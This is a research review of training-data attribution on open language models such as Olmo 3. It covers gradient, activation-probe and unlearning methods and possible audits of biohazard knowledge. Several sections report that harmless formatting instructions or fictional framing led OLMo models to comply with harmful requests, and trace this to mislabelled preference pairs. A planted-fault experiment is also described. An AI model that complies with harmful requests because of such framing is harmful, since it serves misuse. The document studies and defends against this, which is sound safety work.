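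In October 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues investigated why such methods fail (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*). They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that it could only have learned the answers from their documents. When each fact appeared in one document, EK-FAC found that document 70 percent of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, EK-FAC placed only 45 percent of them in its top 50. TRAK, another gradient-based method, fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent. Most of the other gradient-based methods did badly throughout.

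Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. First, a document's score averages over all its tokens, so the few that state the fact have little effect on it. Second, the usual gradient of the training loss for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model predicts a token with 99 percent confidence, this factor shrinks the token's gradient by a factor of 100, even if that token taught the model the fact. This could help explain why Chang and colleagues found common facts hard to trace with TrackStar.

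To address these problems, Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with one that lacks this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, the changes added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of source documents found, depending on the method. For a separate set of real facts, the team deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. The largest deletion lowered factual accuracy by 46 percent when the improved version of EK-FAC ranked the documents, and by 30 percent when the original did.

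Biothreat knowledge has the same features that caused trouble in this benchmark. Many papers repeat the same facts, and many more use the same vocabulary without stating those facts. An auditor who relies on whole-document scores may miss most of the sources. The Bergson study avoided the averaging problem by scoring each token separately, though Yu and colleagues did not test MAGIC.

Comparing internal activity worked very well for Li, Zhao and colleagues but poorly here, probably because the tasks differ. Telling a guide to identity theft from a recycling tip requires only recognizing the kind of text, while finding the source of one fact among hundreds of similar documents requires much more precision. The technique may therefore be a good first step for tracing harmful compliance but a bad one for tracing knowledge.

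### Agreement between methods

Accuracy in fine-tuning tests is only indirect evidence about pretraining. In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small models from scratch on controlled selections of data, using up to 5.6 billion tokens, and tested TrackStar and two other gradient-based methods on grammar and factual knowledge. The examples the methods ranked as influential were relevant on average, but did not always contain the grammatical feature or fact in question. Dai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by deleting indirect evidence about grammar.

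Another way to judge the methods is to see whether they agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) applied 12 methods to seven fine-tuned models, including the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Each method used gradients, the model's internal activity, a separate text-comparison model or shared words.

Methods that used different kinds of information ranked the training data very differently. The correlation between rankings based on gradients and rankings based on text comparison was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time, and their predictions were consistently right more than 75 percent of the time only when both methods used the same kind of information.

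Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong, and some of the methods aren't designed to estimate a causal effect. Still, the disagreement is another reason not to use a keyword search to pick candidates for a gradient method. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing a substitute that needs less compute but uses the same kind of information as the method it replaces.

They also warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report whichever supports a claim they already wanted to make. A developer accused of training on hazardous material could do this as easily as its accuser. An auditor can guard against this suspicion by naming the method before seeing any results and, when the model is small enough, by retraining it without the suspected data.

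## Mapping abilities to regions of the OLMo 3 corpus

Scores for single documents are noisy, and different methods often disagree about them. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) instead sorted Olmo 3's pretraining text into 576 regions and estimated how much an average document from each region affected the 7-billion-parameter model's performance on four tests. Their study seems to be the fullest attempt by outsiders to trace abilities through an open pretraining corpus. They first published it in June 2026 as *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, then revised and renamed it in August.

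The four tests cover social and scientific abilities. The study did not trace any hazardous ability, so it is useful to an auditor mainly as a trial of the method.

### The grid and the sample

After removing repeated documents from Dolma 3 Mix, the team labelled about 1.1 billion of the remaining 1.26 billion with WebOrganizer, a system for sorting web pages. One classifier assigns each document one of 24 topics, such as Health, Literature or Software Development, and another assigns it one of 24 formats, such as Academic Writing, Tutorial or Q&A Forum. Together, the labels form a grid of 576 cells. In a test on pages that a much larger model had labelled confidently, the topic classifier was right 93.5 percent of the time and the format classifier 91.8 percent.

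The cells differ widely in size. Academic Writing on Science & Technology has 44 million documents and 14 percent of the labelled tokens, while Documentation on Social Life has 436 documents. A random sample of the corpus would have left the small cells almost empty, so the team took 10,000 documents from each cell, except in the 17 cells that had fewer. The sample contains 5,678,621 documents and about 10.5 billion tokens, or 0.45 percent of the unique documents.

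The team labeled a sample of web pages and PDFs but not the corpus's separate collections of code, mathematics and reference works. The sample also leaves out the mid-training and long-context data, although the finished base model was trained on both. Question-answering data in the mid-training mix may well have contributed to the model's scores on multiple-choice tests.

### From gradients to a map

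The team scored the documents with TrackStar. They computed gradients for the documents on the base model, which has had no post-training, and gradients for the test questions on Instruct, the assistant version, because it follows the test instructions more reliably. Ruis and colleagues had used the same arrangement. The comparison between the two sets of gradients is approximate because the method corrects for curvature only in the base model and ignores whatever post-training added.

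They averaged the gradients of all the questions in a benchmark into a single query, q. Each document z then received one score per benchmark, and a cell's influence is the average over its n sampled documents:

influence of the cell = (1/n) × [score(z₁, q) + … + score(zₙ, q)]

Finally, they rescaled each benchmark's 576 averages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A cell with a score of +2 is two standard deviations above the average cell. A negative score means that a cell's documents help less than average, though they don't necessarily do harm.

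If each score contains independent random error, averaging 10,000 scores makes the error 100 times smaller. But averaging does not reduce errors that the documents in a cell share. If TrackStar overrates text laid out in short numbered items, it will overrate every cell full of manuals, and the inflated averages will still look stable.

The benchmarks form a two-by-two design, meant to separate the subject of a test from the kind of ability it needs.

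| Benchmark | Intended ability | Questions | Base model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social reasoning | 10,000 | 80.3% |
| MMLU social sciences | Social knowledge | 3,077 | 75.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Scientific reasoning | 1,172 | 83.4% |
| MMLU STEM | Scientific knowledge | 3,018 | 59.7% |

SocialIQA questions are about everyday situations, such as how somebody will feel after a friend lets them down. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. Many of these probably test recall as much as reasoning, so the division is less clear than it looks in the table.

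### Social reasoning and one unusual cell

Across the 576 cells, SocialIQA's scores had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with those of the other three benchmarks, which had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Documentation, the format for technical manuals and source code, was the most influential format for those three. For SocialIQA, it was Customer Support, followed by Documentation and FAQs.

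The cell combining Literature with Customer Support had the highest score of any cell for SocialIQA but negative scores for the other three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score of Literature × Customer Support |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +16.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.92 |
| MMLU STEM | −5.75 |
| MMLU social sciences | −7.31 |

This combination is odd because WebOrganizer defines Customer Support as troubleshooting guides. Matlin and colleagues describe the text as short book-club questions and answers, full of dialogue. Such text could plausibly help a model learn about people's motives, but an auditor would not have guessed this from the label alone.

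The cell with a score of 16 accounts for 44 percent of the variation in SocialIQA's profile, because the squares of a benchmark's 576 rescaled scores add up to 576 and this cell contributes 256. Recalculating from the published scores without it raises SocialIQA's correlations with the other benchmarks to about 0.35. That is still far below 0.76, so social reasoning does differ from the other abilities tested, but by less than it appears from the headline figures.

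The results for whole topics and formats depend on the cell even more. Customer Support's average score for SocialIQA is 1.07, but without the Literature cell it would be 0.42, about the same as Documentation's. Literature also had the largest lead for SocialIQA over ARC-Challenge, at 0.91. Without this cell, that lead falls to about 0.17, well below the 0.48 for Education & Jobs. Matlin and colleagues' confidence interval for the difference between Literature's SocialIQA score and its average on the other three benchmarks runs from 0.01 to 2.94, which may reflect this problem.

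Ai2 summarises the finding by saying that social reasoning draws on narrative and interpersonal writing. The evidence for interpersonal writing is reasonable, since question-and-answer forums and the Social Life topic also scored above average. There is little evidence for narrative, because Creative Writing, the format that includes novels and short stories, scored close to neutral.

The cell is also tiny, with about 34,000 documents and 10 million tokens out of about 2.1 trillion labelled tokens. Taking equal samples from each cell measures the influence of its average document, but a cell whose documents have little influence individually can contribute far more in total if it is large enough. When the team weighted the cells by their tokens, the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA came from larger technical and tutorial cells. An auditor trying to find where most of the ability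 came from would therefore look at those cells, even though the book-club text has unusually high influence per document.

### The unlearning check

The team tested the scores with unlearning, which takes much less compute than retraining. For each topic, they took the 200 documents with the most influence on a benchmark and trained the base model to predict them badly but keep predicting other text well. They then measured how much accuracy the model lost. As a control, they did the same with random documents from the same topic. With three runs for each of 24 topics, they had 72 pairs of results per benchmark.

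| Benchmark | Median extra loss from influential documents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The result for SocialIQA is clear. The MMLU STEM result was significant on one test but not on another, and MMLU social sciences showed no reliable difference. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. But accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed whichever documents the team unlearned, so this reversal may be weak evidence about the influence scores.

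The June paper describes random control sets as large as the influential ones, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the team's data page, lists 1,000 random documents against 200 influential ones. If the data page is right, the SocialIQA result is stronger than it looks, because a fifth as many documents did more damage. The reversal for ARC-Challenge might then be due only to the control's larger size.

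A more basic problem is that the check and the map make different comparisons. The check compares documents *within* a topic, so it tests whether TrackStar can pick out influential documents, not whether Literature matters more than Travel. Yet the team averaged over regions because they considered the scores of single documents too unreliable to interpret.

Another of their experiments tested the regions more directly, with less encouraging results. The team unlearned 2,000 documents from one topic at a time. Unlearning Education & Jobs did the most damage on average, lowering scores by 2.7 points on SocialIQA and 2.6 on MMLU social sciences. Unlearning random documents from the whole corpus did about as much harm as unlearning a typical topic, so most of the topic effects are hard to distinguish from the general damage unlearning causes. Industrial documentation was the highest-scoring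 cell for both MMLU benchmarks, yet unlearning the Industrial topic had little effect on either benchmark.

Matlin and colleagues also tested whether dividing the corpus into topics helped them damage one ability while sparing the rest. In the strictest comparison, restricting unlearning to the topic of the highest-scoring cell caused less selective damage than using the most influential documents from anywhere in the corpus. This held for all three benchmarks with a measurable effect. When they tried three candidate topics first and kept the best, the restriction helped for SocialIQA and MMLU STEM but not for the other two benchmarks. They acknowledge that attribution scores predict the effects of unlearning imperfectly.

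Even a perfect result would be weaker evidence than a removal test, because training a model to predict book-club conversations badly might hurt its social reasoning even if it had never seen those conversations. A good control would be to unlearn similar documents from outside the corpus. If this did as much damage, the check would show that the model uses that kind of text, but not that it learned from the documents in the corpus.

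### Comma and DCLM

The June paper covered only Olmo 3 and left replication on other models to a separate study. The August revision adds a replication on two models of about the same size: Comma, trained on openly licensed text, and DCLM-Baseline, trained on filtered web pages. Matlin and colleagues report that the selective effect of unlearning held on both models but that the map did not transfer. They describe the map as specific to each ecosystem, meaning the combination of a model and its corpus.

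So TrackStar's ability to find documents that matter for social reasoning appears to be fairly general, but the regions where it finds them differ between corpora. This isn't very surprising, since a corpus limited to openly licensed text will have a different supply of informal conversation from one built on the wider web, and a model can only learn from the text it is trained on. However, the models and training recipes also differ, so the comparison can't show which of these differences changed the regions.

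An auditor therefore cannot use the map of Olmo 3 to infer where a closed model learned the same ability. Even for another fully open model, the auditor would have to compute a new map.

### What an auditor loses by averaging

A regional map can show that biomedical papers, for example, help a model answer certain questions, but it can't show which papers, and a developer can hardly delete the whole region.

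Rare documents cause a worse problem because few of them end up in the sample. Suppose that all 24,453 biology papers in the collection released with WMDP were also in Dolma 3, in the cell for academic writing on science and technology. The team sampled 10,000 of that cell's 44 million documents, so we would expect the sample to include about six of the papers. If the papers were in the Health cell instead, we would expect about 15. In either case, the sampled papers would barely affect the cell's average, however much the model had learned from the full set.

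Long documents may also be scored inaccurately. The paper's settings list a limit of 1,024 tokens per batch, with truncation switched on, which suggests that only the opening of longer texts was scored. Academic papers in the largest cell average nearly 7,000 tokens. If the pipeline did truncate them, it would usually have scored the abstract and introduction but missed the laboratory methods, a serious gap in an audit of biological hazards.

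Other work suggests using smaller units instead, as Rathi and Radford did when they filtered tokens. Auditors could combine the approaches, using a regional map to choose where to look and a more accurate method to examine the documents there. The team first planned to release only regional averages, to reduce the risk of exposing particular texts. HCAI-Lab now lists the scores of individual documents as public, so an auditor can at least see whether a cell's average comes from thousands of ordinary documents or a few extreme ones.

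### The cost, and an estimate for the whole corpus

The study used about 37,000 GPU-hours, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia H200 chips. At $2 an hour, that is $74,000.

| Work | H200-equivalent hours | Documents covered |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling topics and formats | 8,000 | 1.10 billion |
| Document gradients | 20,000 | 5.68 million |
| Question gradients and curvature correction | 212 | – |
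| Trial runs | 1,500 | – |
| Unlearning and evaluation | 6,500 | – |

The same money would pay for two training runs of a *Deep Ignorance* model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered. Those models were trained on about a tenth as much text as Olmo 3, but an auditor who already suspects a particular class of documents might learn more from comparing the two models than from a map of the corpus.

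The team has already labelled about 87 percent of the unique documents, and labelling the rest would take little compute by comparison, so full coverage would mainly require more document gradients. Assume that the auditor scores each unique document once, with the same model and software, and that the remaining documents are about as long as those in the sample. (For the labelled part of the corpus, the average lengths are within about 5 percent of each other.) The cost is then

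20,000 × (1,264 million ÷ 5.68 million) ≈ 4.5 million GPU-hours

That is about $9 million, and more than three times the chip-hours that Ai2 needed to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

Better software could greatly reduce this cost. In principle, computing a document's gradient takes about as much work as training on it once. At the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* runs, which used a model of nearly the same size, 10.5 billion tokens would take about 300 GPU-hours instead of 20,000. The team computed a separate gradient for every document, at high numerical precision and in small batches, which probably explains much of the difference. If an auditor could match ordinary training speed, the full corpus would take about 70,000 GPU-hours, or $140,000. That is a minimum, and the real cost would be somewhere between it and the earlier estimate.

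Storage is harder to estimate. The paper gives 8 kilobytes per document, which would come to about 10 terabytes for the corpus. But it also describes keeping 256 numbers for each of the model's weight matrices, which would take far more space.

### Repeating the study with a hazard benchmark

A first attempt might take perhaps only a few hundred GPU-hours, because HCAI-Lab has published the gradient index for the sampled documents. An auditor could compute gradients for the WMDP questions, recalculate the correction that depends on them, and score the existing sample. Unlearning on the same scale would add several thousand GPU-hours.

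The model would first have to score well above chance on WMDP. It should do so in biology, where the older 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 already scored 67 percent. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, slightly more than ARC-Challenge has in total, but only 408 chemistry questions, so the chemistry map would be noisier.

The comparison tests would need more careful choice. An auditor would probably learn very little from a map of WMDP biology alone, because it would mostly highlight scientific and medical papers. The auditor should compare it with a map of ordinary biology questions of the same format and difficulty, and should also compare the three WMDP subjects (biology, cybersecurity and chemistry) with one another. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) looks for the parts of a model that matter for each subject and reports that they do not separate cleanly by subject. The subjects' sources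 in the training data could overlap in the same way.

The sample would need the largest changes. WebOrganizer puts physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics under one topic, so an auditor would have to split that topic finely enough to separate virology from botany, then draw many more documents from the relevant parts. To trace cybersecurity skills, the auditor would also have to add the code collection, which the present sample omits. Any audit should add the mid-training data, and recompute the gradients for long papers if the current ones stop at the first thousand tokens. Computing the new document gradients for these changes would take about 3,500 GPU-hours per million documents with the team's software.

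The unlearning check would need a test of ordinary biology as a second control, alongside random documents from the same topic. If unlearning the top-ranked papers lowered scores on WMDP and ordinary biology equally, the auditor would have found text that teaches biology but would have no evidence that it contributes specifically to the hazard.

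## Preference examples that made OLMo comply with harmful requests

Post-training strongly affects whether a model helps with a dangerous request, and it uses much less data than pretraining. In 2026, two studies traced weakened refusals in OLMo and related models to one part of the post-training data, the pairs of better and worse answers. Both studies involved Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally and sells tools based on its research.

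### How a model learns from pairs

The OLMo developers begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. They then use preference training, which gives each prompt a chosen answer and a rejected one and adjusts the model to favour the chosen one.

The OLMo recipe does this with direct preference optimization, or DPO. For each pair, DPO measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, the supervised model:

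Δ = log [p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)] − log [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)]

Here p is the probability the model now gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability the supervised model gave it. Training reduces

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

When training starts, Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1, and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. Then Δ is log 4, σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The loss would fall by the same amount if the chosen answer's probability stayed the same and the rejected one's fell to a quarter of its original value.

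The formula doesn't account for why one answer was chosen over the other. If the chosen answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses, training makes the refusal less likely, and the effect can spread to similar prompts.

Such pairs can get into a dataset by accident. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how Ai2 built the pairs for OLMo 2. Models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. Ai2 used the highest-graded answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. If a rubric gives credit for following instructions, a mocking poem in the requested style can easily outscore a polite refusal.

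### Formatting instructions that weakened refusals

In February 2026, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri reported that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had picked up a weakness during DPO. It still refused plain harmful requests, but often complied if the user added a harmless instruction about format. For instance, it refused every time when asked to spread false information about a competitor, but complied in 95 of 100 attempts when the user added "no more than 50 words". The supervised model refused both versions every time.

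The researchers measured the weakness on 120 such prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The weakness was even more pronounced in the 32-billion-parameter model.

To find the pairs responsible, they built a probe, here a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the behaviour. They started with 150 harmful requests that only the DPO model answered, and only with a formatting instruction attached. For each request, they fed both models' responses through the supervised model, averaged its internal activity over each response, and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant response's. The probe was the mean of the 150 differences.

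They then calculated the same kind of difference for all 378,000 training pairs, subtracting the activity for the rejected answer from the activity for the chosen one. They ranked the pairs by the cosine between this difference and the probe. A cosine of 1 would mean that the difference pointed in exactly the direction of the unwanted change, and −1 would mean the opposite direction. The scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59.

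To check the probe, the researchers added it to the supervised model's internal activity as the model responded. The model began complying with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but its responses to the same requests without one barely changed. The probe had therefore captured this particular weakness, not just a general tendency to comply with harmful requests.

In each of the five top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a request for crude, sexual or mocking writing, and the rejected answer refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer refused and the rejected answer complied. One of these chosen answers declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The dataset trained the model both to comply and to refuse, sometimes with little relation to how harmful the request was.

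### Removing the pairs or swapping their labels

Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8 percent of the total, and repeating DPO cut harmful responses by 63 percent compared with training on all the pairs. Harmful responses were also less common than after removing the same number of random pairs. Scores for mathematics and instruction following hardly changed, though the appendix reports slightly more refusals of harmless requests.

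Swapping the labels on the same pairs, so that DPO favoured the refusals, cut harmful responses by 78 percent and slightly lowered the mathematics score. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the pairs were mislabelled, which is plausible given the examples. But swapping also gives the model thousands of new examples of refusing, so the extra reduction is weak evidence of where the behaviour came from, as with the penalised tokens in the toxicity research. The effect of removing the pairs is better evidence.

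The largest reduction, 84 percent, came from dropping every pair that included an answer from any of four models in the pool. This method is blunt, since it would delete more than a third of the dataset if all 20 models contributed equally. Each way of ranking the pairs also picked out a different set of four models.

The researchers compared the probe with two other ways of ranking pairs. They adapted LESS, a gradient-based method, to DPO, and had the language model GPT-5-mini rate the toxicity of both answers in each pair.

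| Ranking method | What it compares | Cost of ranking all the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Internal activity | About $30 (12 H100-hours) |
| LESS | Gradients | About $320 (128 H100-hours) |
| Language-model judge | Toxicity of the two answers | $500 |

Removing 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour most when the probe chose them, but both alternatives did better for the smallest deletion, 3,000 pairs. This evidence gives an auditor who wants a short list of the worst examples no reason to prefer the probe.

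The $30 also doesn't include the work of finding the 150 requests. The team generated 8,000 prompts and collected 100 responses to each from both models, with and without formatting instructions. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million responses. At the price per response implied by the judge's $500, this scoring would cost about $2,100. LESS used the same 150 requests, so only the judge avoids this expense. An auditor could probably use far fewer responses, but the probe is cheap only for someone who already has good examples of the behaviour.

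*Concept Influence* (2026) supports the general approach. It reports that, in its tests, simple probes performed about as well as classical influence functions and were more than ten times faster.

### Forecasting changes before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, published in June 2026, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues tried to predict what a preference dataset would teach a model before training on it, which Goodfire calls predictive data debugging. They studied the 259,922 preference pairs in Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3. They made their predictions using Llama 3.1 8B, which they had fine-tuned on Dolci's example answers.

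The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as refusal or bold type. The main version of the forecast has five steps:

1. Run both answers in every pair through the supervised model and record which features are active in each.
2. Group the features that tend to be active together. This produced 814 groups.
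3. Sort the pairs into 512 clusters by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen.
4. For each cluster and each feature group, measure whether the features appear more in the chosen answers or the rejected ones, and compare this with the rest of the dataset.
5. Discard any result that doesn't point the same way in both halves of the data.

For a single pair, the measurement in the fourth step is

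u = (features active only in the chosen answer − features active only in the rejected answer) / features in the group

Suppose a group of 10 features responds to refusals. In one pair, one feature is active only in the chosen answer and six are active only in the rejected answer, so u is −0.5. If u averages −0.4 across a cluster of pairs about crime stories and 0.05 everywhere else, the difference is −0.45. This difference predicts that training on these pairs will make the model refuse less often in the context of crime stories.

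The third step keeps the test from being circular. If the researchers had grouped pairs by which answer was chosen, they would inevitably have found clusters with a strong preference one way or the other.

Another version of the method starts from the prompts and looks for the kinds of responses that were labeled as preferred when a prompt concerns a certain subject. This version is better at finding narrow behaviors.

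Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and measured how the features in the model's responses changed. The main version of the forecasting method accounted for 90 percent of the variation between feature groups, and the prompt-based version for 58 percent. These are strong results for a forecast made without any training run. However, the test prompts came from Dolci, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of request. The researchers also used the same features to make the forecasts and to check them, so if DPO caused a change that the features don't capture, the method could miss it and still score just as well.

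### Weaker refusals in Dolci

The forecast picked out clusters of preference pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Goodfire's research summary, *Predictive Data Debugging*, says that many of the examples set a harmful request in a fictional world without real-world ethics. The chosen answer complies, while the rejected answer refuses. Before DPO, the model refused a request for illegal weapons advice framed as material for a thriller, but afterwards it tried to help.

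Bhalla and colleagues corrected the data by using a probe to score how strongly each answer refused. They then removed the 5 percent of pairs in which the rejected answer refused most strongly compared with the chosen one, about 13,000 pairs in Dolci. They repeated the experiment on two Olmo models and on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Tulu 3, an older Ai2 preference dataset. The general score in the table is the average accuracy on 17 tests, mostly of reasoning and mathematics.

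| Model | Harmful responses before DPO | After DPO on all pairs | After DPO with 5% removed | General score before DPO | After DPO on all pairs | After DPO with 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 40.4 | 43.4 | 42.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 54.1 | 62.9 | 63.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 58.8 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 50.7 | 62.3 | 62.2 |

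Removing the pairs reduced harmful responses in all four models and kept nearly all the improvement in general ability. In the two Olmo models and Tulu 3, the rate of harmful responses was then well below its level before DPO. The remaining pairs seem to have taught these models to refuse, and the removed pairs had been counteracting that.

The comparison doesn't include a run with a random 5 percent removed, but random deletion probably wouldn't have the same effect, since it would leave the balance between the two kinds of pair about the same. The corrected Olmo 3 7B also answered slightly fewer harmless test requests than the model trained with ordinary DPO, at 93.2 percent compared with 98.0 percent. Before DPO, the model answered 89.6 percent.

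Bhalla and colleagues reduced harmful responses further with reward shaping, which leaves the data unchanged and adds a term to the DPO loss that favours refusals. It cut the rate of harmful responses for Olmo 3 7B to 1.4 percent, but the model then answered only 80.4 percent of harmless requests. Reward shaping can also push a model further towards refusing than anything in the data would, so its success is poor evidence about the source of the problem.

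### A habit nobody had thought to test for

The prompt-based forecast also turned up a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. In the examples the researchers give, the chosen answer was a detailed scene and the rejected answer was a polite refusal. After DPO, the model wrote such stories with more enthusiasm, a change that probably no one would have thought to test for.

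The forecast was right about the direction of the change, but removing the pairs did not prevent it. The researchers had GPT-5.5 score the model's stories from 1 to 7 for typical features of the genre. They ran similar tests on two other habits from the forecast.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO on all pairs | After DPO without the suspected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-fiction score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
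| Web links that did not work, on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 28% |

Filtering by keyword instead of by cluster gave a fan-fiction score of 3.83, which is hardly better. The team also removed 9,732 pairs to reduce broken links, but still saw nearly ten times as many as before DPO.

In Matlin and colleagues' scheme, the fan-fiction result supports a prediction claim but not an intervention claim. Bhalla and colleagues suggest a reason. They found a much larger cluster of the same fan fiction in the supervised fine-tuning examples. The model may have learned the genre there, and other preference pairs that reward playing along with odd requests could then have brought it out.

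Goodfire also planted a known fault by adding responses full of goblins to about 5 percent of the training data. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to one set of prompts, and four corrections made these mentions less frequent. According to the paper, the researchers built their goblin detector from separate examples of the behavior, so the experiment tests the corrections more than the pipeline's ability to find a fault. The company makes a broader claim, presenting the experiment as proof that the pipeline can both find and fix one.

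### Finding the stage with published checkpoints

Both studies could start with the preference data because Ai2 had released checkpoints from just before and just after DPO. For Olmo 3, testing the checkpoint from the end of each training stage could narrow the search from trillions of tokens of pretraining text and 2.15 million supervised examples to about 260,000 preference pairs.

In July 2026, another group of researchers did this for a much broader range of behaviour. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 about 44,000 queries, each involving a choice between two values, and compared the results from five points in its training. Its values changed most during supervised fine-tuning for the assistant version, when safety-related values became more prominent, and during DPO, when they became less prominent. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little, perhaps because it only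 rewarded answers that a program could check.

That pattern agrees with Goodfire's finding that DPO weakened refusals. But much of the change in values was a change in how readily the model refused, so the two results overlap more than they seem to.

A model may learn a behaviour at an earlier stage of training than the one in which it appears. The fan fiction became more prominent during DPO, but most of the known examples were in the supervised data. An auditor should therefore search the earlier stages for similar text before concluding that the preference pairs were the source. The auditor can also test the effect of removing every suspicious pair. If the behaviour persists, there is reason to examine the earlier stages.

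### Why tracing worked for refusals

The small dataset helped a great deal. The probe scored all 378,000 pairs in 12 GPU-hours, whereas Matlin and Chakraborty needed 20,000 hours of gradient calculations to cover less than half a percent of Olmo 3's pretraining documents.

The labels may have helped even more. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, such as the topic, and leaves something closer to what the model learns from DPO. A web page in a pretraining corpus has no rejected version to subtract, so it is much harder to separate the page's subject from its effect on the model.

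Retraining also took little enough compute to repeat, since each run started from the supervised checkpoint and went through the pairs once. Xiao and Aranguri could compare three rankings at several deletion sizes, and Bhalla and colleagues tried up to 19 settings on each of their two smaller models. In Ai2 (2026), an account of the research, Goodfire's Leon Bergen credits the open release, saying "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed".

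Refusal is also unusually easy to trace. Earlier research found that it is controlled by a fairly simple direction in a model's internal activity, which a probe can detect. The fan fiction and the broken links were harder to remove, even with the same kind of data, and attempts to remove behaviours that Olmo 3 learned in supervised training have mostly failed. Hazardous knowledge would be even harder to trace, since a model is unlikely to have learned it from preference pairs.

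Even for refusals, the evidence applies only to groups of pairs. Nobody retrained the model with only the top-ranked pair removed, and removing it would probably make no measurable difference. Deleting 30,000 pairs still left 37 percent of the harmful responses, so either other data must also have contributed or the model had generalised from pairs that the probe ranked lower.

### Who has repeated the work

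Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. In its summary of the June study, it advertises Silico, a platform that includes the same techniques, and invites readers to sign up. Aranguri worked on both studies, so they are not independent. *Concept Influence* is only partly independent, since its lead author, Matthew Kowal, also co-wrote the June study.

The July study of values is the closest thing to an outside check. It confirmed that Olmo 3 became less safe during DPO. It also used the probe method to look for the source of another fault, a tendency to validate users' delusions, and found that the top-ranked pair favoured an answer over a refusal. But it did not remove the top-ranked pairs for that fault and retrain the model. It also notes that some pair will always rank first, and that a ranking can't explain why the pairs that taught the opposite lesson had less effect.

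*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) used sparse-autoencoder features to trace refusals in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to individual training examples. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. This suggests that features can help identify unhelpful training data, but the study covered only 200 supervised examples and no preference pairs.

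No outside team seems to have repeated either of Goodfire's removal experiments on refusals. The models and preference pairs are public, so a university laboratory could repeat them. The most useful addition would be two runs on Dolci, one with a random 5 percent of the pairs removed and one with the same number removed by a simple keyword search for refusals.

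## Tests in which the true source is known

Goodfire could check its rankings by retraining, but this is seldom practical for a pretraining corpus. Nobody knows in advance which of a billion documents taught a model a given fact, so there is also no known source to compare a ranking against. Researchers get around this by training a model on facts they made up, or on bad examples they chose, and then testing whether an attribution method identifies that material as the source. Yu and colleagues did this with invented facts, and Goodfire did it with the goblins it planted.

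### Invented encyclopedia articles

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that don't exist. They also made several versions of each article. Some reword it and keep the facts. Others, which they call anti-documents, keep the subject and much of the wording but delete or change the facts that the test questions are about.

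Suppose an article says that the engineer Tomas Verrill built the Oslen bridge in 1911. Its anti-document describes the same engineer and bridge but leaves out the year. A search engine would rate both as equally relevant to a question about when Verrill built the bridge, but the model could have learned the answer only from the original.

The researchers further trained nine open-weight chat models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on all this text but not on the questions. They then asked the models the questions and had each method rank the documents for each answer. A method succeeded if it placed the original article or a faithful rewording in its top ten. The table gives the success rate, averaged over the nine models.

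| How the question was put | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
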